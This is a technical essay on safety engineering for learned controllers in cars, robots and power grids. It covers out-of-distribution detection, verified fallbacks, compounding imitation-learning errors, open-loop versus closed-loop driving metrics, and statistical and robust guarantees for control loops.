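Checking more frames does not necessarily make a detector more likely to catch unfamiliar inputs. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot's inputs are correlated over time. A car usually meets one kind of weather during a trip, even if its training data mix all kinds. A detector that misses 5% of frames may therefore work on 19 trips out of 20 and miss every frame on the other. If its misses were independent, it would almost never miss ten frames in a row.

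False alarms also add risk. At one decision per second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 36 unnecessary handovers an hour. Suppose one in ten million of these handovers leads to harm, and the fallback fails in 1% of the unfamiliar situations where it takes over.

| Cause of harm | Calculation | Harm per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Missed unfamiliar conditions | 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 × 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fallback fails after a correct alarm | 10⁻⁴ × 0.95 × 0.01 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
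| Unnecessary handovers | 36 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | about 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Without a detector, the rate would be 10⁻⁴ × 0.1, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, so on these illustrative numbers the detector and fallback together only halve the risk. The car would be safer without them if more than about one in four million unnecessary handovers led to harm.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. The engineer can also require an alarm in several successive frames, although this delays the handover and helps less when false alarms persist from one frame to the next.

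### Whether a verified fallback is enough

Supporters of this design may answer that the learned part needs no guarantee if engineers have verified the fallback. Their best argument comes from the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. Engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe, and a monitor switches to that controller before the system leaves the set. If the monitor and the simple controller work as specified, the system stays safe whatever the complex controller does. The switch depends on the state of the machine, so the design doesn't have to detect unfamiliar inputs.

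The argument is valid, but the set of recoverable states depends on conditions outside the machine. Suppose the fallback is to brake fully, the sensors detect an obstacle 60 metres ahead, and one second passes before the brakes act. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, the car travels 20 metres before braking and 29 while braking, so it stops in time. On ice, braking alone takes 204 metres, and the car can stop within 60 metres only if it is travelling at no more than about 10 metres per second when the obstacle appears. So if ice triggers the alarm at 20 metres per second, a fallback that engineers verified only on dry roads fails.

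The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows the same dependence in a system without learned predictors. Ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the trained crew as the fallback. They had to fly manually at high altitude, at night, with unreliable speed readings and less automatic protection against a stall. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Similarly, the outage that caused Waymo's cars in San Francisco to request help also overloaded the remote workers who served as their fallback.

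Stopping can itself be dangerous. In the drone example of Sinha and colleagues, the engineer must make sure the drone does not land on a busy road when its sensing is limited. They regard certifying a monitor and a fallback together in such a complex system as largely unstudied. Choosing among several fallbacks is also difficult, because an alarm may not identify what has changed. In experiments with small photographs, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several detectors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well but gave different kinds of unfamiliar image very similar scores.

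A car would not need to detect ice if it always drove slowly enough to stop on it within the range of its sensors, but it would then travel at 36 km/h on a dry motorway. To drive faster when the road is dry, it needs an estimate of friction that is reliable in all weather. It also has to detect obstacles at any speed. If the fallback and the main planner share a learned detector, both fail when it misses a pedestrian, so the fallback needs either a separate sensor or a detector that engineers can trust.

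## Why accuracy on recorded data is not safety in the loop

The conditions that call for a fallback mostly come from outside the car, such as ice or snow. But a car can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own actions, on a dry road that it has driven a hundred times. Policy-induced shift is a difference between the recorded and the operating distribution that the controller itself causes, because its actions determine which states the system visits next. (A policy is the rule that turns each input into an action.)

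### How a small steering error grows

For illustration, suppose a camera model estimates how far a car is from the centre of its lane, and a controller steers to correct the estimated deviation. The recordings come from a human driver who stayed within 20 cm of the centre.

1. The car is in the centre of the lane. The model's estimate is wrong by 10 cm, a normal error on the recordings, and the controller moves the car 10 cm to the right.
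2. The camera now views the lane from 10 cm off centre. The recordings contain fewer views like this, and the next estimate is wrong by 18 cm in the same direction. After the correction, the car is 18 cm to the right.
3. Views from 18 cm off centre are rare in the recordings. The next error is 35 cm.
4. No recording shows the lane from 35 cm off centre. The next error is 80 cm, and the wheels cross the lane marking.

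This model's errors on the recordings are about 10 cm. A human driver was steering, so each new frame shows the lane from near the centre, whatever the model estimated in the previous frame. Testing a model on recordings like this is called open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's output steers a real or simulated car, so its errors affect its later inputs. A conformal bound of 15 cm calibrated on the recordings may hold for 99% of errors, but only for views that a human driver produces.

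Weather forecasting does not have this problem because forecasts don't affect the weather. A weather service can therefore test a new model on last year's records, and the score is a fair guide to the model's accuracy next year unless the climate or the instruments change.

A car's planner partly determines the traffic that its predictor has to forecast. If the planner keeps a large distance from other vehicles, more of them cut in, and the forecasting errors differ from those in the log. If an engineer then enlarges the safety disc to cover the new errors, the car becomes more cautious, which changes the traffic and the errors again.

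Unlike snow, policy-induced shift can be produced on demand, by letting the finished controller drive. Methods that certify whole trajectories start by treating each full drive with that controller as one case.

### The same error in two loops

A system with a single number as its state shows how much depends on the loop. Let x be the deviation from the lane centre, and let the model add the same error e at every step:

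next x = a × x + e

At each step, the car and controller together multiply any existing deviation by a. If the car starts in the centre, the deviation after t steps is e × (aᵗ − 1)/(a − 1), or te when a = 1.

| Factor a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5e | 9.9e | stays below 10e |
| 1.0 | 10e | 50e | grows in proportion to time |
| 1.1 | 15.9e | 1,164e | grows exponentially |

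With an error of 1 cm per step, the first car never strays more than 10 cm from the centre, while the third would be more than 11 metres off after 50 steps. Both cars have the same error on recorded data because a test on recordings measures e but not a.

A more accurate model only delays the third car's departure from its lane. If the car has 80 cm to spare on each side and the model's error is 1 cm per step, it leaves the lane at the 24th step. Reducing the error to 1 mm per step delays this to the 47th step. For the first car, the same improvement reduces the largest deviation tenfold.

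The learned model can also change a, the factor by which the loop multiplies each deviation. Suppose this factor would be 0.9 if the model's error were a constant e, but the error is actually e + 0.2x because the model is less accurate on views from off centre. The next deviation is then 0.9x + 0.2x + e, so the factor is 1.1 and deviations grow. The extra term is zero in recordings made exactly at the lane centre, so no number of them would reveal it.

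### Mistakes over a long drive

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert, such as a human driver, so that it chooses the expert's action in each state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution fails here, since the policy influences the states on which it will be tested. Their bound on the damage is

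expected cost of the learned policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

The horizon T is the number of steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability, averaged over the steps, that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits.

The proof uses little more than Boole's inequality. Over T steps, the probability that the policy ever departs from the expert's path is at most Tε. After it departs, we know nothing about the states it will reach, so every later step may go wrong, which adds at most T to the total loss. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε. If each mistake affected only its own step, the bound on the added loss would be Tε.

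The first half of this argument also shows that the total variation distance between the expert's drives and the policy's drives is at most Tε. An engineer can therefore use recorded data to estimate the size of a shift caused by the policy, whereas she has to assume the size of a shift caused by snow or a new city. The estimate is too coarse for strict targets, though, because even with an error rate of one in 10,000, the distance may be as large as 0.06 after a minute of driving at ten steps a second (600 steps).

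The number of mistakes can actually grow with the square of T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The model receives the correct previous item in training, but its own previous output in use. The published formula for the number of mistakes fits a sequence in which one error makes all later outputs wrong until a second error cancels it. For an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives the following results:

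| Steps | Expected mistakes with correct inputs | Expected mistakes with the model's own outputs | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Many systems behave better than this. A driver who misjudges a bend usually corrects the error in the next second, and if a policy has learned to do the same, one mistake doesn't keep causing errors for the rest of the drive.

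### Collecting data with the learner at the wheel

Recordings of a good driver contain few examples of recovery, because good drivers rarely need to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which works in rounds.

1. The expert drives, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The learned policy drives. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action she would have taken there.
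3. The engineer adds these cases to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The states in the training data then come increasingly from the policy's own driving. With enough rounds, at least one policy in the series satisfies

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + uTε_N + a constant

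Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. ε_N is the error rate of the single best policy, chosen in hindsight, on the states collected in all N rounds.

The improvement depends on u. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. The error rate ε_N may also be higher than the old ε, because the policy now has to match the expert in awkward states as well as ordinary ones. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks do not generally have.

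"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tests DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space that karts can fall off. A linear controller steered five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. When it learned only from a human player's laps, adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because nearly all of them showed the same good driving. DAgger also trains on the human's steering choices for situations the controller reaches while driving. With one lap of about 1,000 training examples collected per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

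A second test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The policy trained on its play often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because the expert's recordings contained no example of how to get out of that position. The policies trained by DAgger reached this position in later rounds and learned to escape it.

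For cars and aircraft, the second step is the difficult one, because an unfinished policy has to reach dangerous states before the expert can label them. That is harmless in a game but unacceptable in traffic. Engineers can use a simulator or let a safety driver take over early, but a simulator provides only simulated states, and early takeovers leave out the worst cases. They can also generate the missing states artificially. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions ChauffeurNet, whose training included synthetic disturbances of the car's path so that it would learn to recover.

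### Continuous actions and exponential growth

Under the quadratic bound, any difference between the policy's action and the expert's is a mistake. This suits a game with a few buttons, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learned policy will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. The error rate ε is then effectively 1, and the bound allows a cost of T² when the cost cannot exceed T. A useful theory has to account for how far apart the two angles are.

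Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, asked how much such errors can grow in a system that seems easy to control. The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each, from an expert whose action depends only on the current state. The system is stable both without control and under the expert's control, in the strong sense that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

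They construct a family of such systems with two properties. A suitable algorithm can learn the expert's actions on the demonstrated states with an average error of about ε_n, which falls towards zero as n grows. But for every algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, some system in the family makes the extra cost in operation at least

C × min(1.05ᴴ × ε_n, 1/(ML²))

The constant C depends on neither n nor H. L limits how steeply the policy's average action changes with the state, and M limits how sharply that slope changes. 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200 steps. If ε_n is 1/n, a drive that is 100 steps longer therefore takes about 130 times as many demonstrations to reach the same bound.

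### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses a pair of possible worlds, like the one with the icy junction. The state has two components, a deviation d and a second quantity z, and the controller can push each of them by an amount u₁ or u₂. For one choice of the paper's parameter, the two systems are:

- **System 1:** next d = 1.4d + 0.6z + u₁, and next z = −0.6d + 0.2z + u₂
- **System 2:** next d = −0.9d + 0.6z + u₁, and next z = 0.2z + u₂

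Left alone, both systems settle to zero. In system 1, a deviation would grow by 40% per step on its own, but it also changes z, which pushes it back toward zero.

Each system has its own expert, who removes any deviation in one step. The expert for system 1 uses u₁ = −1.4d − 0.6z, and the expert for system 2 uses u₁ = 0.9d − 0.6z. In the demonstrations that involve these equations, d is always zero, so both experts choose u₁ = −0.6z and u₂ = 0. Both systems then respond identically, and the learner cannot tell which system it has from any number of demonstrations.

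An accurate imitator must copy the −0.6z, which cancels the push that kept system 1 stable. Only its response to a deviation can vary, so its action is u₁ = kd − 0.6z for some number k. The next deviation is then (1.4 + k)d in system 1 and (k − 0.9)d in system 2. Deviations shrink in system 1 only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system 2 only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no k shrinks them in both. The best compromise, k = −0.25, multiplies the size of the deviation by 1.15 per step in either system, or by about a thousand in 50 steps.

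The first deviation comes from ordinary learning error. Half of the runs start in another region, where the learner can only approximate the correct first action because it is a complicated function of the state. The expert's action leads to d = 0, and the learner's leads to a deviation of roughly ε_n, which then grows.

A learner could leave the system alone, which is safe in both cases, but it would not imitate the expert. The growth therefore comes from combining the system with an imperfect copy of a good controller. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the learned policy and the true system together shrink disturbances, the extra cost is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data. This matches the first car in the scalar example, whose deviation stayed below 10e.

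The theorem is easy to overread, because it depends on several conditions.

- The learner has only the demonstrations. It does not know the equations of the system, and it cannot try out actions or put further questions to the expert.
- The policy is simple. It uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution everywhere.
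- The demonstrations contain no examples of the deviation that grows.
- The bound holds for the worst system in the family. Smooth policies can work well on many other stable systems.
- The growth is exponential only up to the limit of 1/(ML²), apart from the constant.

A stronger result holds for systems that are unstable without control, such as a balancing robot. Even if an expert can stabilise the system, the errors of any method that learns only from demonstrations can double at each step up to a fixed limit, whatever kind of policy the method returns. This theorem applies only when the state has many components, at least 43 for a horizon of 100 steps.

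### Ways around the result

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to know the system's equations. An engineer who knows them can limit her search to policies that stabilise the system, although the search may take a lot of computation. For the two systems above, she would know whether to choose k near −1.4 or near 0.9. Car and aircraft makers have good equations for their own machines under normal conditions, but not for how other drivers respond.

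Better demonstrations also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrated states are spread out enough in every direction. Randomly disturbing the expert's actions can produce such data if the controls can move the system in every direction. For example, a driver who occasionally swerves on a test track and then recovers shows what to do when d is not zero.

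The other remedies use more complicated policies. With action chunking, the policy computes several actions at once, and the system carries them out without using new measurements of the state. Small errors then cannot feed back into the policy during a chunk, and a stable system reduces them by itself. However, a car controlled this way would react more slowly to a vehicle that brakes in the middle of a chunk.

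Diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise, can vary their randomness with the state. A simplified example shows why this can help. Suppose a deviation x becomes either 1.1x or −1.1x at each step, and the learner has no information about which. If it adds 1.1x or −1.1x with equal probability, each step is equally likely to cancel the deviation or to make it 2.2 times as large. After ten steps, a deviation remains in only one run out of 1,024, but in that run it is about 2,700 times its original size. This may be acceptable for a robot that sorts parcels, but a safety engineer would worry about the run in which the deviation remains.

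In the same example, a policy with memory can do better by comparing the first deviation with the next to determine the sign, then cancelling the remaining deviation.

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran simulations on the difficult system from their proof. Ordinary imitation performed worse in the loop as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Over long runs, a policy that produced pure random noise did better than all the learned policies, because the system damps noise by itself. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary imitation, and executing chunks of actions improved them further. These simulations confirm that performance in the loop can worsen while offline accuracy improves, but they do not show how often this happens in practice, because the system was designed to be difficult.

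### Open-loop and closed-loop driving scores

The traditional open-loop score for driving planners is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that this score had no meaningful correlation with closed-loop driving quality. In that year's competition on nuPlan, a planning benchmark, the method with the best open-loop score drove poorly in the closed loop. On a different dataset, another group came close to the best open-loop results with a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other vehicles.

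Displacement error is still used to evaluate planners. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) measures it in motorway work zones, up to two seconds ahead, along with the share of frames in which the planned path would hit an obstacle. In each recorded frame the car is where the human driver put it, so these scores don't measure what happens after a planner has drifted towards a barrier.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, is a better guide to closed-loop performance. NAVSIM checks a four-second planned path for collisions, departures from the drivable area, short times to collision, lack of progress and discomfort. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths regardless of the plan. A composite score multiplies the collision and drivable-area scores by a weighted average of the rest. For the closed-loop benchmark, they used Bench2Drive, which has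 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator and other vehicles that respond to the car. Its driving score multiplies the completed share of each route by a penalty for every infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

The study took scores from published tables and compared how error and driving performance ranked the systems. The Spearman correlation, ρ, is 1 when two scores rank the systems in the same order and −1 when they rank them in reverse order. An error measure that perfectly predicted the driving ranking would have a ρ of −1, because the systems with the lowest error would drive best.

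| Open-loop measure | Systems | ρ with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 (p = 0.43) |
| NAVSIM composite score | 8 | 0.90 (p = 0.002) |
| Progress alone | 8 | 0.83 |
| Drivable area alone | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision alone | 8 | 0.59 |
| Collisions alone | 8 | 0.45 |

The first result is weak evidence because seven systems are too few to show that there is no correlation. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around −0.36 runs from about −0.88 to 0.54, which includes a strong correlation in the expected direction. The seven pairs of scores printed in the paper also give a ρ of about −0.14, not the reported −0.36. Both values are compatible with a useless measure and with a fairly good one.

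The correlation of 0.90 is better established, with an interval from about 0.53 to 0.98. It supports the idea that checking a plan for collisions and progress is more informative than measuring its distance from a human's path. But the two correlations come from different sets of systems and different closed-loop scoring rules, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. The planner Hydra-NeXt, for example, scores 65.9 under one set of rules and 73.9 under the other.

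The correlation of 0.45 is weak evidence that avoiding collisions offline matters little. The eight collision scores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so they barely distinguish the planners, and the interval around 0.45 runs from about −0.37 to 0.88. The driving score also rewards completing the route, so it does not measure safety alone. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also explain that the rules behind these eight driving scores count slow driving separately, so the cause remains unclear.

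A planner can also score well on short clips and still fail often on whole routes. SparseDriveV2 had a collision score of 98.5 on NAVSIM's four-second plans and the highest driving score of the eight, but it completed only 70% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. The two benchmarks use different scenes, so compounding errors may not explain the whole gap.

Offline scores are a better guide within one family of models than across families. In a 2025 report cited by Wang and colleagues, Waymo researchers increased the data and computing power for one type of model and found that its open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law. Wang and colleagues add that this relationship breaks down between different architectures. A company that trains a larger version of the same planner can therefore use the offline loss to judge whether it is likely to drive better, but if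 it changes the architecture, it needs new closed-loop tests before it can rely on that loss again.

Those tests have limits too. Wang and colleagues note that the same model's driving score can vary by about five points between runs, and most published scores come from a single run. Bench2Drive runs in simulation, with computer-generated camera images and programmed vehicles that respond to the car. It also tests one automated car at a time, so it could not have reproduced how Waymo's cars delayed one another during the San Francisco power cut.

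## Guarantees for the whole control loop

A closed-loop test can support a statistical guarantee if the engineer counts each whole drive, rather than each forecast, as one case. The controller influences everything within a drive, but the drives can still be independent draws. Engineers can also deal with policy-induced shift by bounding the model's error in every state the controller might reach, limiting how far the shift can grow when they change the controller, or checking a random sample of the running system's decisions. An older approach from control theory is to prove safety for every disturbance up to a stated size.

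### Whole episodes with the final controller

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) simulated a car that overtakes a slower vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction. The car's ordinary controller drives forward without avoiding the other vehicles. A safety filter checks each of its commands and overrides the dangerous ones.

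The filter comes from reachability analysis. Let h(x) be positive when the car is clear of the other vehicles and on the road, and zero or negative otherwise. The value of a state x is

V(x) = the largest, over all ways of driving on from x, of the smallest h along the way

If V(x) is positive, some way of driving avoids failure; otherwise, failure is inevitable. The filter predicts the next state and accepts the command only if V is positive there. The computation needed to find V exactly grows exponentially with the number of state variables. This task has ten, so Tabbara and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate V and the safest actions.

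Because a learned V may be too optimistic, Tabbara and colleagues subtracted a conformal margin from it, which they calculated from 10,000 simulated states. The filter then intervenes earlier, in states its training data hardly covered. They trained five networks separately. The car crashed or left the road in 22% of 50 runs with the network that had the largest margin, 2% with the one that had the smallest, and 46% without a filter. They attribute the failures with the largest margin to excessive caution, and they acknowledge that exchangeability may not hold when the margin is calculated.

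They therefore add a second step with the controller fixed. They draw N starting states independently from the distribution expected in operation, run the controller from each, and count the number of failed runs, k. They prove that the probability of a safe run has a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. For N = 1,000 and k = 0, its mean is 1,000/1,001, or 99.90%, and its fifth percentile is 0.05^(1/1,000), or 99.70%.

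These two numbers are not equally reliable, because k comes from the data. A Beta distribution describes how coverage varies between calibration sets when the engineer fixes the rank in advance. But a finished controller has a single, fixed probability of a safe run, which doesn't depend on the test results. The proof sets α to (k + 1)/(N + 1) after counting the failures, although the conformal theorem it relies on requires α to be fixed in advance. For k = 0, it concludes that a new run is safe with a probability of at least 99.90%. But if the true failure rate is 0.2%, about 14% of sets of 1,000 runs contain no failures, and each would lead to this false claim. The 99.90% is therefore a slightly cautious estimate of the probability of a safe run, not a lower bound on it.

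The fifth percentile is still valid because it solves the same binomial equation as the test-set method, which works for any observed k. The engineer can claim a failure rate of at most 0.30% with 95% confidence, which the zero-failure bound already allowed. She would need a Bayesian prior to treat the whole Beta curve as a description of this controller's safety.

She also has to choose the controller before the runs. If she instead tests five filters for 1,000 runs each and keeps one that never failed, she has to divide δ by five, which raises the limit to 0.46%.

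Tabbara and colleagues also combined their five networks, using whichever gave the highest calibrated value at each step. The combination failed in 2 of 50 runs, so its failure rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. The guarantee assumes that the starting states in testing match those in operation. The simulation drew them from a fixed range, and the other vehicles never changed speed. On real roads, this method is limited, like any other test, by the zero-failure bound and the need to retest after every software change.

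### The worst error anywhere in a room

A bound that holds in every state does not depend on the robot's route, so it still holds if engineers change the planner. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) derived such a bound in *Perceive With Confidence* for a four-legged robot that crosses a room full of chairs. A pre-trained network draws boxes around the chairs, and a planner keeps the robot out of the boxes.

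1. Collect a set of rooms in which the true positions of the chairs are known.
2. In each room, run the network from every state the robot could be in. Find the smallest distance by which the sides of the boxes must move outward to enclose the chairs in all of these views.
3. Use this distance as the room's score, and choose a conformal threshold from the scores of all the rooms.
4. In operation, enlarge every box by the threshold.

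Each case is now a room, so the rooms must be exchangeable, but the states within a room need not be. Dixit and colleagues also fix the rank of the threshold before seeing the scores, which avoids the problem with k. They wanted the boxes to be correct in 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence over the choice of calibration rooms. This allows about 43 of 400 calibration rooms to score above the threshold, compared with 59 for a guarantee that holds only on average.

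The threshold was 0.73 metres, which turns a chair half a metre wide into an obstacle almost two metres wide. The robot can still get through because it only avoids the overlap of all the enlarged boxes so far, which shrinks as the robot moves. If the boxes contain the chairs from every viewpoint, their overlap does too.

The comparison method calibrated the error averaged over both states and rooms, and enlarged the boxes by only 0.02 metres. Each method guided the robot through the same 30 real chair layouts, and the robot was safe in 90% of them with the worst-case threshold. With the averaged threshold, it misclassified occupied space as free in every layout and hit a chair in half of them.

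This is strong evidence that an average over states can hide the errors that cause collisions. It is weaker evidence for the 85% figure, because three failures in 30 are consistent with a failure rate as high as 24%. The threshold also came from simulated rooms, so the theorem did not cover the real ones.

The guarantee assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms and that nothing in them moves. It is also stated for every state, but Dixit and colleagues used a fixed sample of states, and the network could make a larger error between two of them. Because the worst view determines a room's score, views that no sensible planner would choose can enlarge the boxes everywhere.

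### A budget for each change of controller

A barrier function is a function h of the state that is at least zero exactly when the state is safe, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a required clearance. The controller may let h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. If this holds at every moment, h never becomes negative. At each step, the controller chooses the command closest to the one it would otherwise give that satisfies the condition.

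The condition depends on a model of how the machine moves. If the model's predicted rate of change of the state is wrong by at most r, the controller stays safe by requiring

predicted rate of change of h + γh ≥ r × (steepness of h)

An engineer might use conformal prediction to estimate r from recorded runs. But using this r changes the controller, which takes the system to other states, where the model's error may be larger than r.

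*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. The state is a number x, which starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. The model predicts that x changes at a rate equal to the command u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u. The original controller always sets u = −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The model's largest error over two units of time is below 1.34 in 90% of runs.

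With r = 1.34, h = x and γ = 0.5, the new controller must choose u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.84 for any x up to 1. The model predicts that this raises x, but x actually falls at a rate of at least 0.84, so every run becomes unsafe within 1.2 units of time. The example is extreme because the model has the direction of the command's effect wrong, and a single test of a positive command would reveal the error. But the recorded runs contained no positive commands, so more runs of the same kind would not have revealed it.

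Their remedy is to change the controller in rounds and allow for the effect of each change. Suppose they can prove that changing the margin from r_old to r_new changes the largest model error in any run by at most κ times the difference. They run the old controller, compute the conformal threshold q of its errors, and choose the smallest new margin that satisfies

r_new ≥ q + κ × |r_new − r_old|

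For example, if κ = 0.3 and r_old = 2, the new margin is about 1.62 when q = 1.5 and about 2.71 when q = 2.5. The next controller, using the new margin, keeps the system safe with probability at least 1 − α, and this guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ over the recorded runs. The margin settles near a fixed value if κ is less than 1/3.

In a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aimed to keep the model error within the margin in 90% of runs. Their method achieved 99.8%, while reusing the first threshold achieved 66.8% and updating the threshold without allowing for the change in controller achieved 87.2%. The experiment therefore confirms that the error bound can fail when the controller changes. It does not show that this was dangerous in the maze, because none of the three methods ever left the safe set. The 99.8% also reflects a cautious calibration,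 which uses the 198th smallest error from 200 runs per round to support a 90% claim with 95% confidence.

The guarantee depends mostly on the constant κ. Deriving κ requires bounds on how sharply the true, unknown system responds to changes in state and command. κ also grows exponentially with the length of a run, because small differences between two controllers can grow in the feedback loop. An engineer can instead estimate the bounds from data, but this gives somewhat less confidence and assumes that the data include the states and commands at which the system responds most sharply.

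### Auditing a running power grid

Grid operators require that the loss of any single line leave the rest of the grid within its limits, a rule known as N-1 security. A full check requires simulating every possible outage with a full power-flow calculation. On a standard test grid with 300 connection points (buses), simulating one outage takes about 12 milliseconds and simulating all of them takes about three seconds, which is too slow to repeat for every action a controller considers. Operators therefore score the outages with a fast linear estimate and run the full calculation only for those that look dangerous.

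In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) first tested a score threshold calibrated on past data. Among past outages that scored below it, at most 15% overloaded a line. When the loads rose, this share reached 50% to 86% on two of three test grids. A controller that runs the grid closer to its limits changes how likely an outage with a given score is to overload a line, so P(y | x) changes along with P(x). On PEGASE, a grid with 1,354 buses, 97% of the outages that overloaded a line under stress had a score that predicted no overload. No threshold can separate such outages from harmless ones, so adjusting the threshold after each error still left a violation rate of about 50%.

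Manoharan's method uses the linear estimate only to save work. Every time the controller sets the grid to a new operating point, the software does the following.

1. Score all possible outages with the linear estimate.
2. Choose some of them at random, regardless of score, and run the full calculation on these.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, use the random sample to compute an upper confidence limit on the share of outages below the threshold that overload a line. Move to the next threshold as long as the limit is at most α.
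4. Run the full calculation on every outage above the last accepted threshold, and skip the rest.

The software draws its sample at random from an existing list of outages, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about earlier operating points or the controller. An engineer creates exchangeability in the same way when she draws both the calibration encounters and the new one from the same log. If the linear estimate becomes useless, no threshold passes and the software checks every outage.

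| Screening rule on PEGASE under stress | Unchecked outages that overload a line | Share of full calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | 33.5% | 1% |
| Linear estimate with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold from past data | 67.1% | almost none |
| Highest-scoring outages, as many as the audit checks | 6.8% | 47% |
| Random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

At single operating points on the three grids, the audit saved 29% to 75% of the full calculations. Manoharan produced most of these shifts by scaling the loads. In another test, Manoharan replaced the usual rule for sharing out generation with a controller that minimised cost without considering outages, and the share of outages that overload a line rose from 30% to 61%. The old threshold let through 16.6%, only slightly above the 15% budget. The audit kept the rate to 4.3% but saved only 16% of the calculations. The case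 for auditing is therefore clearer for heavy loads than for the one change of controller.

The guarantee covers overheated lines, not voltage problems, and assumes the full calculation is correct. It also limits only a rate, so up to 15% of the outages below the threshold may overload a line. Lowering this limit, α, soon requires more audited outages than the list contains. At 90% confidence, α = 0.15 requires at least 15 audited outages without a violation, and α = 10⁻⁶ would require 2.3 million. PEGASE has only 1,751 possible line outages, so checking all of them would take less work.

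Grid software can check a forecast by calculating what would happen if a line failed. A car could not use this method in the same way, because no calculation can determine what the driver ahead is about to do. The car's operator can check a forecast only after the other vehicle has moved.

### Proofs for every disturbance up to a limit

In classical robust control, the engineer assumes that disturbances and measurement errors stay below stated limits, then proves that the system is safe for every combination within those limits. The proof doesn't use probabilities. The earlier arguments about tyre grip limits and verified fallbacks are of this kind.

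Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, extend this approach to a camera. They assume that the machine follows known linear equations and that a learned model estimates part of its state, such as its position, from images. They also assume that near each training example, the model's error changes by at most S for each unit of distance. Then

error in a new state ≤ error at the training example + S × distance from it

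The bound is useful only near the training data, and the controller can keep the machine there only if the error is small. Each of these conditions supports the other, so the proof has to treat them together. Suppose errors of up to e push the car at most g × e from the training states, and the error at those states is at most e₀. Then e ≤ e₀ + S × g × e, and therefore

e ≤ e₀ / (1 − S × g), provided that S × g is less than 1

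In the earlier lane-keeping example with a factor of 0.9, a constant error moves the car by up to ten times the error's size, so g is 10. With S = 0.05, the errors stay below 2e₀ and the car stays within 20e₀ of the centre. With S = 0.2, S × g is 2 and the proof correctly fails, since the car in that example drifted out of its lane.

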